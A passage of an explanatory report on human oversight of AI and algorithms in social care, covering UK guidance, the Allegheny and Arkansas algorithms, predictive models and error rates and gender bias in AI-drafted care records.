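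The case for grading is that social workers have limited time. If a worker has an hour to check ten drafts, dividing it equally gives each draft six minutes. Spending two minutes on each of eight routine notes leaves 22 minutes for each of two assessments, which is probably a better use of the hour if the worker has sorted the drafts correctly.

However, the importance of a record often becomes clear only later. BASW contrasts its recommendations example with the transcript of a routine administrative meeting, which is an easy case. An ordinary note of a home visit is harder to judge because it may never matter again, or a sentence from it may reach a court. A worker who spent two minutes checking the note made a reasonable choice at the time, but people who rely on it later may not know how brief that check was.

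Scotland also grades scrutiny by risk, but McLaughlin and colleagues give much of the work to organisations. They encourage each one to have a group that oversees AI and to keep reassessing risks after a tool is in use. This leaves less of the grading to a tired social worker at the end of the day. It also makes the grading coarser, because a committee can set a risk level for home visit notes in general but can't tell which visit will end up in court.

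### Reviewing each plan or monitoring the system

English care providers face two accounts of human oversight. The Department of Health and Social Care's September guide requires a member of care staff to review any care plan that AI helped to write. The CQC defines human oversight as continuous monitoring and evaluation of AI outputs and processes, and does not mention signing off individual records.

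In a care home with 40 residents and 40 AI-assisted plans, the department's rule means that somebody reads all 40. A manager could plausibly satisfy the CQC's principle by examining ten plans each quarter, tracking complaints and changing the prompt when a problem recurs. Reading every plan is better for finding a mistake in one resident's plan, such as food she is allergic to, while comparing many plans is better for finding a pattern, such as the tool repeatedly understating what people need at night. Doing both would catch more mistakes but takes time, and the CQC itself warns that human oversight can increase workload.

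The department also asks staff to check only that a plan is accurate, though in the same passage it acknowledges limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised plans. A reviewer who followed the instruction exactly would pass a plan that was accurate in every line but could fit almost any resident with dementia.

The guide's treatment of sensors fits the co-pilot principle less well. The department describes AI-backed sensors as able "to think independently", much like a human. This is an overstatement, because the sensors detect patterns in movement, sound or vital signs and alert a caregiver. The caregiver can judge an alert. But the department also recommends acoustic monitoring to reduce night-time checks, and on a night without an alert, the caregiver has no output to review. Residents may well benefit, since frequent checks disturb their sleep. Still, the lack of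 an alert in effect determines that nobody looks in, and a rule about reviewing outputs doesn't cover that.

The Oxford definition does cover it, because its test is the effect on people. AI use is responsible if it supports, and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach", values such as independence, dignity, and choice and control. A sensor that lets someone sleep undisturbed might pass without human review, while a care plan that a manager has signed could fail if it takes away a resident's choices. This test seems closer to what people who draw on care have reason to want, but it is harder to apply. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether anyone reviewed a plan, but not whether the plan respects someone's dignity. The same sensor may also increase independence and intrude on privacy, and the word "unfairly" allows some breaches without settling who judges them.

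### What happens to the time saved

Some versions also put conditions on employers. BASW wants any capacity that AI frees to go into relationship-based work, not to justify bigger caseloads or fewer posts. McLaughlin and colleagues do not see AI "on its own" as a way to reduce headcount, which leaves more room for job cuts than BASW's condition does. Worcestershire's proposal to cut posts while AI takes on paperwork appears to conflict with BASW's condition, whatever the council's reasons, but it could still meet every requirement about human judgement.

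Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said in the November announcement that less administration would mean more time listening to children. The announcement's main figures come from a pilot in Swindon's adult services, where the time spent writing up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the assessment conversation fell from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. The department presents both as successes. Social workers who don't have to stop and take notes can cover the same topics faster, and some people will be glad of a shorter visit. But the conversation is when the social worker listens, and cutting it by an hour leaves less time for someone to mention in passing that they eat little but toast. The co-pilot principle allows this, because the social worker still makes the decision.

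### "Identifying gaps in support"

The November press release lists "identifying gaps in support" as one use of AI tools, along with transcription and translation. The phrase could describe two very different tasks. The first is comparing records. For example, if a care plan includes a weekly break for a carer but the file shows none since March, the tool flags the discrepancy. This is a good use of software because a social worker can check the discrepancy in a minute and missing it could do real harm.

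In the second task, the software compares a person's life with some standard of what they need. Suppose it reads the file of the 82-year-old who has fallen twice and reports that she needs a stair rail but no more help with meals. To reach that conclusion, it has to work out what she can't do, decide whether that matters enough to count as a need, and compare it with the help she gets. The first two steps make up much of a Care Act assessment. A social worker can easily reject the stair rail, but if the software has missed a need for help with meals, that is harder to notice, because a worker in a hurry may take the list as confirmation that somebody has already considered her eating.

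The versions differ on this second task. The roundtable's version would forbid it, unless the word "role" is read as having no effect. BASW's would allow it with close scrutiny, and the CQC's would allow it if the provider monitored the results and a human still decided. The press release doesn't indicate which task the government had in mind.

Councils' own procedures contain the same ambiguity. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) lists voice-to-text software and data analysis "to help identify risks early" among current uses of AI. Voice-to-text software can do little more than typing, while the data analysis may mean a predictive risk model, which can affect who gets a visit before any social worker has formed a view.

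## Algorithms that scored families or set care hours

Predictive risk models reached social work well before AI scribes, so researchers have had longer to study what workers do when they see a computer's answer before making a decision. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have seen a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report about a child, and they can go against it. In Arkansas, from January 2016, an algorithm set the number of hours of home care a disabled person received, and the nurse who did the assessment could not change it. The two systems look like opposites on the override test, which is whether a worker can realistically depart from the output. Most of the research on both systems predates 2025, and Allegheny has changed its model since the earliest studies.

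### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate the most serious allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. For other reports, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, staff choose whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool applies only to these discretionary reports. They make up about four-fifths of the total, according to *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county Department of Human Services' summary of a Stanford University evaluation.

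The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, and could draw on 800 items of administrative data. These covered earlier referrals, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health services, for the adults as well as the children. That version predicted both new referrals and the child's removal from home. The county later stopped predicting new referrals because families could score highly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The tool now estimates only the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this more loosely as the likelihood of "experiencing harm".

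The software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score originally covering a twentieth of children ranked by risk. In the first version, screeners saw the highest score of any child in the household, so for a family whose three children scored 6, 9 and 18, they saw 18.

One measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to a randomly chosen one who wasn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills's experiment with a similar tool in Colorado, cites an internal Allegheny figure of 0.72. The model therefore ranks the wrong child higher in about 28 of every 100 such pairs, so its scores are informative but far too unreliable to act on alone.

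The county has set defaults at both ends of the scale. If a household scores 18 to 20 and includes a child under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. An intake supervisor can override either default, and supervisors regularly do. For all other households, the screener sees the score and the software preselects nothing. Investigators never see the scores, which stops a high score from influencing how they judge what they find in the home.

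The low-risk default has attracted less attention than the high-risk one, but its mistakes are harder to find. A social worker who visits a family during an unnecessary investigation can close the case, but when the county wrongly dismisses a report, nobody visits, and the county may learn of the mistake only when someone else calls the hotline.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

For part of the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault gave screeners some incorrect scores. The live system returned zeros for certain items in people's histories, so a parent with a long record could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied this fault, which would have been unethical to introduce on purpose. They calculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the score shown on the screen. In most of the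 11,802 referrals in their sample, the two scores were the same or close.

Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range, so it is unlikely that screeners were just being cautious at random.

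Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. At the time, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, which a screener could override only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all referrals with that label and 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation because of what the caller said, but the nine-point difference is modest. The "correct" score was only the one the model would have produced without the fault, so the study shows that workers noticed missing data but gives much less evidence about whether they could spot a mistake in the model itself.

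The tool still affected staff decisions, mostly by changing which families they investigated. Before it was introduced, staff investigated 58 per cent of the referrals it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71 per cent. The share of all referrals they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

### Racial disparity with and without the workers

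*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues) compared the decisions that Allegheny staff made between 2016 and 2018 with those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They found that the tool's decisions alone would have led to investigations of 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers with access to the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 7.1 points.

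No one at the county was proposing to let the tool decide alone. The comparison also depends on the researchers' cut-off. They assumed that every child the tool rated high risk would be investigated, about 59 per cent of the Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47 per cent. A stricter cut-off narrows the gap. If only children with the mandatory label were investigated, the rates would be 32.5 per cent for Black children and 20.8 per cent for white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the workers', so the main finding holds.

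But the gap in the workers' decisions was already 7.8 points before the tool existed. With the tool, their decisions showed much less disparity than the tool alone would have produced, though hardly any change from their own earlier decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no significant change in disparities in the early period. The overrides seem mainly to have stopped the tool from widening an existing gap.

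The re-analysis also reversed a finding about accuracy. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent, but on the corrected data the workers were right for 50.4 per cent and the tool for 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. That seems right, and the reversal is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

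### The county's case for the tool

A 2022 Associated Press investigation raised concerns about the tool's reliability and its potential to harden racial disparities. The US Justice Department was reportedly examining the tool in 2023. According to Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the county replied that the evidence suggested smaller racial disparities in screening, and that staff made the final decisions.

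It relies mainly on three studies. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the Stanford evaluators whom the county commissioned, compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) compared the Black–white gap in referrals that the tool scored with the gap in referrals that it didn't affect. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. The figures show how much of the original gap disappeared:

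| Study | Investigations | Cases opened | Removals from home | Children's hospital stays for injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 32% (not significant) | 92% | 100% (not significant) | Not measured |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 46% | 91% | 73% | Not measured |
| Grimon and Mills | 50% | Not reported | Not reported | 56% |

The agreement between the studies is encouraging, and the Colorado trial is especially strong evidence because it randomised when workers had the tool. Some of the other evidence is weaker than the county suggests. The most striking finding, that the racial gap in removals disappeared, was not statistically significant in the Stanford evaluation, and the county repeated it in its 2024 review without mentioning this. The county also called the Rittenhouse study independent, although Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that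 developed the tool. The period covered by the Stanford comparison extends into the pandemic, which the evaluators said made their work harder.

These results don't necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues, who studied the first version of the model. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the third, between July 2019 and December 2020, after the county had changed both the model and its policies. They estimated that for the highest-risk referrals the racial gap in investigations fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. A narrower gap doesn't show that the county investigated the right families, because it could treat Black and white families equally and still make the wrong decisions about both.

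Figures on racial gaps cannot answer every objection. The county's review describes a study in which Logan Stapleton and others held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers. The participants worried that the tool would reproduce racism, and the county fairly points out that nobody had shown them the evidence on racial gaps. But they also thought that the money spent on the models would help families more if it were spent in other ways, and that the tools extended surveillance. The county writes that the concerns "did not appear justified", but the last two are objections to its choices, and a more accurate model would not answer them.

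### How screeners used and resisted the score

Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the county's call screeners. The model calculates its score only from the database. Screeners used details of the allegation to explain what was happening in the family, and then decided how much weight to give the score.

The screeners' training had not covered which data the model used or how much each item counted, so they reran it with slightly different information to see how the score changed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as a collaborative "game" for learning about the tool. Some of the workers' conclusions were wrong, and a screener who overrides a score because of a false belief about the model can only reach the right decision by luck.

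Some of the workers' reasons for discounting data were better. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research as Cheng and colleagues' paper, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. The worker thought a prison sentence from ten years earlier had nothing to do with the family's present situation. The model has no rule for ignoring old sentences, so if they were correlated with later removals in the training data, they could raise a family's score whatever had happened since.

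Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, some were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and some thought the county discounted their feedback. In its own review, the county reports all of this but concludes that the research as a whole shows the tool has not overridden human participation. That is probably correct on average. In an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins, far too many for the process to have become automatic. But the average can include some screeners who dispute every doubtful score and others who have given up disagreeing.

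In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers discussing referrals and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. That makes sense, as a score of 10 out of 20 gives a worker little reason to change their mind. A high rate of disagreement with a tool can therefore overstate how much workers check its scores, because some of the disagreement comes from workers who ignored the score.

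### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until the end of 2015, a state nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. From January 2016, the nurse asked a long list of standard questions and entered the answers into a computer. An algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, used some of the answers to put the person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

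*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), Colin Lecher's investigation for the technology site The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her weekly help fell from 56 hours to 32 after her 2016 assessment, although her condition hadn't improved, and the nurse could not explain or change the result. Some people gained hours under the system, but many lost them. Recipients told the state courts that they were going without food, staying in soiled clothes and running a greater risk of falls because nobody was there to help.

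The state argued that when nurses used their own judgement, two people with similar needs could get different hours depending on who visited, and that a common formula would treat them alike. That is an advantage, and Allegheny made a similar case for more consistent screening. But a formula also applies its errors consistently. Lecher reported that the software vendor had used a version that failed to account for diabetes, and that a separate coding mistake involving cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The errors came to light after Legal Aid of Arkansas, a charity that represents people who can't afford a lawyer, sued the state.

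A nurse with discretion could have seen that a woman still couldn't get out of bed alone and left her care hours unchanged, even without finding the faulty code. In Allegheny, the screeners corrected for many faulty scores without knowing there was a fault.

The courts intervened because of inadequate notice, not the algorithm's accuracy. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court found that the state's notices did not explain the cuts well enough for people to contest them. A state judge temporarily blocked the use of RUGs for a group of recipients led by Bradley Ledgerwood, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the system because it had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule. None of these decisions held that an algorithm may not set care hours, so a state that gave proper notice and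 clear explanations could have tried again with a very similar system.

In 2019 Arkansas brought in a different assessment rather than return to RUGs. A nurse works out the hours task by task from a state list of standard times. The nurse can show the person the calculation and discuss it with them, but it is still a formula, and how much it supports the nurse's judgement depends on how freely she can depart from the list.

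By the definitions used here, RUGs was decision-making AI, or at least decision-making software, even though a professional took part in every case. People could appeal, but appealing was little use to someone who didn't know how the computer had produced the result.

### Predictive models in four English councils

What Works for Children's Social Care, a government-funded English research centre now part of the charity Foundations, published *Machine Learning in Children's Services: Does It Work?* in 2020. Its researchers worked with four councils and used past cases to build 32 models that predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would later become more serious. They checked the predictions against what had happened, and no social worker used the models on a live case.

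Before starting, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision, which reflects how often a model is right about the children it flags, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. None of the 32 models reached it. On average, a model missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten children it flagged were not at risk. If 100 children were at risk, a model with those error rates would flag 50 children, of whom 20 were at risk, and miss the other 80 at-risk children.

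Adding text from social workers' reports and assessments did not improve the predictions. This was disappointing, because much of what a social worker knows about a family is in that text. But the language models of 2026 read such text far better than the methods available then. The researchers' check for bias was inconclusive.

These results can't be compared directly with Allegheny's AUC of 0.72, because AUC measures how well a model ranks children against each other, while precision also depends on how rare the outcome is. A model can rank children reasonably well and still be wrong about most of those it flags if few children in the whole group come to harm. Allegheny also had advantages that a single English council would struggle to match, including linked data from several public services.

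The English study contains no evidence about overrides, but it gives some idea of how often workers would need to override the model. Because 60 per cent of its flags were wrong, a careful worker would have to reject most of them, and would still have no prompt to look at the 80 children the model missed. The project ended as research. English councils still use data to look for risk, as Sutton's recent description of its adult services shows, and the study is a good reason to ask any of them for test results.

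### The federal push since March 2026

By contrast, the Administration for Children and Families, the US federal agency responsible for child welfare, argued in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026) that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than the manual checklists most American agencies use. Some evidence supports this. In a Californian comparison described in Allegheny's review, 74.9 per cent of the children in a model's top risk group later entered foster care, against 50.3 per cent of an equally large group chosen by a standard checklist.

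On 28 May the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for predictive analytics pilots, citing an executive order by President Trump that told it to expand states' use of such technology. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) links the money to a target of one foster home for every child in foster care, to be met partly by diverting low-risk families from the system. Eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation won grants of roughly $600,000 each for three-year pilots due to begin on 30 September. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* quotes Alex Adams, who heads the agency, as saying that all of them "focus on decision support, not decision making". States that didn't win a grant can claim half of certain costs from the federal government.

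Adams is making the same distinction that British guidance relies on. Whether it will hold in practice depends on details that the ten jurisdictions have yet to work out, such as what happens when a worker disagrees. The agency requires them to train staff, set up quality checks and evaluate the results, and has said that the tools are no substitute for a strong workforce. That caution matters because an agency short of staff has the strongest reason to accept the default, and Linda Spears, who leads the Child Welfare League of America, told Nextgov that the field has a workforce crisis.

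The federal plans also go well beyond hotline screening, the use that researchers have studied most. The March brief also lists supervising active investigations, monitoring children at home and matching children with foster carers. Allegheny hides its score from investigators. If another agency shows a score to the people supervising an investigation, the studies of Allegheny's hotline can't establish that staff would resist a wrong score equally well, because they would see it while collecting the evidence they need to check it.

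### What the overrides depended on

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test why the Allegheny screeners were able to correct wrong scores. They suggested several causes after discussions with county staff.

The most important factor was probably that screeners had information from outside the score. They had heard or read the allegation, and they could open the original records, where a parent's history was still correct when the live system had given the model a zero. A worker who has only the tool's output can't check it this way. The manager in the earlier example has the same problem, however conscientious she is, because the summary she reads leaves out the remark about toast.

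Looking at the records takes time. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, and an experiment in Colorado by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that a similar tool cut the time per referral by about 5 per cent. A saving that small leaves staff time to check the records. An agency that bought a model to halve the time per referral would take away much of the time that made the overrides possible.

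Experience also seems to matter. The screeners in the fault study had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job without them. Ten years after the tool arrived, and in a field with high turnover, many screeners have presumably never worked without it. The fault occurred when screeners were probably best able to correct it, so the same fault could have more serious effects today.

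Workers also need to be able to disagree with the algorithm without being punished. There is less evidence for this, because no study has compared screeners who feared sanction with screeners who didn't. In Allegheny, disagreement is an ordinary part of the process because a supervisor can approve it the same day, but the pressure that Kawakami and colleagues heard about suggests that a formal right to override is not always enough. The county plans to give screeners feedback on which kinds of override improve or weaken their performance. They could learn a great deal from this, as long as they don't come to think each override counts against them.

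The Arkansas nurses met the first of these conditions and probably some of the others. They visited people at home, could see who was unable to reach the toilet alone, and had been setting care hours for years. But the state had taken away their authority to change the hours, so they could not use what they knew to give anyone more care.

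## What AI-drafted records get wrong

Like the Allegheny screeners, social workers checking an AI scribe's draft have other information to compare it with. They remember the visit and may have the recording. Later readers often have only the text, and many mistakes leave it looking complete. The table sorts errors by how they arise between the conversation and the summary. The examples of the invented suicidal thoughts and the cat were reported by social workers, and the others are hypothetical.

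| Error | How it arises | Example | Could someone with only the draft notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | Speech recognition picks the wrong word or name | A mother says her ex-partner visits "some days" and the record has "Sundays" | Only if the result is nonsense |
| Wrong attribution or lost context | The summary gives a remark to the wrong person, or drops what it was about | A son's view that his mother copes well appears as her own | Rarely |
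| Omission | The language model leaves something out | An older woman's remark that she lives on toast | Rarely |
| Invented content | The language model adds something nobody said | Suicidal thoughts that the client never mentioned | Only if it is implausible or contradicts the rest |
| Irrelevant detail | The language model keeps small talk | Someone's cat on a child's file | Usually |
| Altered tone or voice | The language model rewords what people said | "I hate strangers washing me" becomes "expresses dissatisfaction with personal care" | The stiff style, but not the original words |

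### From speech to transcript

In the CELCIS webinar on transcription tools, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said academic research had found that speech recognition performs worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English. Background noise also affects the transcript. Social workers had told the institute that hospital recordings generally produced poor transcripts, and that recordings of a large family shouting over each other could too. A man whose speech is slurred after a stroke may therefore get a worse transcript, and may also find it harder to explain what is wrong with it.

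AI-drafted social work records can get names wrong. Bruff's interviewees had seen misspelled names in care records and, more seriously, the names of the wrong people. Yet *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, which compared six products for family doctors, found no errors in names or numbers. This could be because a medical consultation usually has two speakers and few names, while a child protection meeting may involve three siblings, two fathers and several professionals. Someone who knows the family would spot a wrong name quickly, but a night-shift worker who doesn't know them might miss it.

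AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated medical appointments in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. They repeated only 3 and 2 of the mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words, probably because the clinician's original English was also on the recording. In one exchange the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A social worker who doesn't speak the language could be in the room, check the draft carefully and still miss an error like this.

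### From transcript to summary

A summary can be wrong even when every word of the transcript is right. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give examples from American clinics. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Another attributed a doctor's comment about a side effect to the patient. The same mistake could easily happen on home visits, where relatives often answer for the person. If a woman looks at the floor while her son says she feels she is managing well, the draft may record this as her own statement, and a manager reading it would not know that her son had said it.

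Context can disappear in the same way. A tired mother complaining about her teenage son's bedroom might laugh and say she could murder him. If the record gives only her words, under a heading for risk, they look like a threat.

Leaving out important details and including irrelevant ones are both failures to select what matters. Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway Council told the CELCIS audience that the "general meeting" template in Magic Notes keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the template for formal supervision removes them. His council also gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to copy. The examples should make the drafts sound more like good social work, but a template that removes small talk could also remove the remark about toast, since people often mention such things in passing. A cat can be relevant too, if an older woman is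 refusing to go into hospital because nobody else would feed it.

Irrelevant details are easy to delete if somebody reads the draft, but they can still do harm by crowding out what matters. Bruff described a document that mentioned things like the weather or someone's pets when the worker wanted it to explain that the parents' intense arguments were distressing the child. Someone who was there would have to add that explanation.

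Tone is harder to classify as an error because every fact in a draft may be correct. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in BASW's magazine *Professional Social Work*, quotes a complaint that the drafts were "very academic and very formal". One social worker told Bruff's team that the way her tool referred to children in her care was "horrific", and she spent a lot of time correcting it. A manager can recognise this style but can't recover the child's own words from it, and those words may be the most valuable part of the file for an adult who reads it decades later.

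### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

Much of what is known about these errors in British social work comes from *Scribe and Prejudice?*, a study the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. The researchers carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools in their work with adults or children. The others included senior managers responsible for buying and evaluating the tools, and experts from industry and universities.

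The social workers were mostly enthusiastic, and some described big improvements in their working lives, but Bruff said even the keenest had come across errors. The most serious was a draft that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had said nothing of the kind. CARE gives a more alarming account, in which such warnings have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker noticed the false statement and removed it before it reached the council's system. If it had stayed in, a later reader would have had little reason to doubt it, and in a parent's file it could have influenced a decision about their children.

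Other errors did get through. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law, lists pets and jokes among the irrelevant material that the study found entering children's files. The social worker who mentioned the cat thought that a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. None of the interviewees reported errors in their own records, though some had seen what they took to be AI errors in colleagues' work. At least some of them had probably missed errors too, since people can't report a mistake they haven't noticed. It is also possible, though less likely, that the institute happened to interview careful people.

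For the same reason, interviews can't establish an error rate, and the researchers didn't claim they could. A social worker who remembers one false report of suicidal thoughts may have seen it once in 50 drafts or once in 2,000. Interviewees are also more likely to mention shocking or funny errors, so interviews probably give too much weight to invented content and too little to omissions. Bruff said it was hard to know how often errors occurred because councils' own evaluations tended to measure time saved. Parker, an associate director at the institute, added that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias.

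### Measured error rates in health care

Taylor and colleagues give one of the fuller breakdowns of errors in AI-drafted health records. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day as the appointment, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

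| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where the doctor rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, while 19 drafts (5.3 per cent) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. The doctors gave the top two ratings to 11 per cent of omissions and 22 per cent of hallucinations. One draft included an invented diagnosis of diabetes, which is a worse error than leaving out a spine clinic appointment.

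These figures probably understate omissions. Doctors counted something as omitted only if they would have put it in their own note, and they weren't asked to compare the draft with the recording. If a patient mentioned something that both the doctor and the software ignored, it wasn't counted. The low figure for bias has a similar weakness, since a doctor looking at one patient's note has nothing to compare it with. The doctors were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for.

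Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, mentions studies with hallucination rates of 1 to 3 per cent, and notes that some define hallucination narrowly while others include omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories and found 46 errors in 2,160 pieces of information, or 2 per cent. In one case, the scribe recorded that a patient with a prawn allergy had no known allergies. An error rate of 2 per cent of items is comparable to one of 18 per cent of notes, because each note contains many items. If a note contains 20 items and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of notes will contain at least one error.

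The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, Canada, concluded in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that the province had not adequately evaluated the AI scribes it approved for doctors. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), 9 of the 20 products invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded the wrong drug. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that all 20 had some problem.

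Those figures are shares of products, and the tests used only two simulated conversations. If every product summarised both, there were 40 notes, and since nine products invented content, between 9 and 18 of those notes were faulty. That is still far too many for products with government approval. But two scripts can't represent everything that happens in a surgery, and one difficult drug name could have caused errors in a dozen products.

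The health studies mostly agree that omissions are the most common error. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, published in June 2026, found that both hallucinations and omissions were infrequent when clinicians audited their own notes, but it cites other research in which omissions were most common. Social work is likely to show the same pattern, perhaps more strongly, because a home visit can last an hour or more and the important remark may contain no technical term for the software to pick out. Error rates could be higher or lower than in a clinic, and the products have changed since 2024.

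### Gender differences in summaries of care records

Some omissions are random and may roughly even out across a council's records. They are more worrying if they fall more heavily on one group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this by giving language models pairs of texts that were the same except for the person's gender. A model passes if its summaries of "Mrs Smith" and "Mr Smith" don't differ systematically.

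Rickman started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, recorded by a London council between 2010 and 2020. He left out texts that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3, a language model, corrected the spelling and rewrote each text with the gender changed, and software checked that the two versions in each pair had the same number of sentences and words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

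Four models then summarised every text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, while BART and T5 were from 2019 and served as a benchmark. Rickman compared how positive or negative the summaries were, how often they used words linked to themes such as physical health, and which individual words they used.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of these measures, but Gemma showed many. Its summaries of men used about 5 per cent more words about physical health and 8 per cent more about mental health. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men, and "complex" 167 times about men and 105 times about women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man had a "complex medical history, no care package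 and poor mobility", while the woman's version read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

Both of those last summaries may be faithful to parts of the original, but a manager deciding how urgently to send help would react to them very differently. The gap came mostly from Gemma leaving out or softening women's health problems, rather than from invention. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added one absent from the source.

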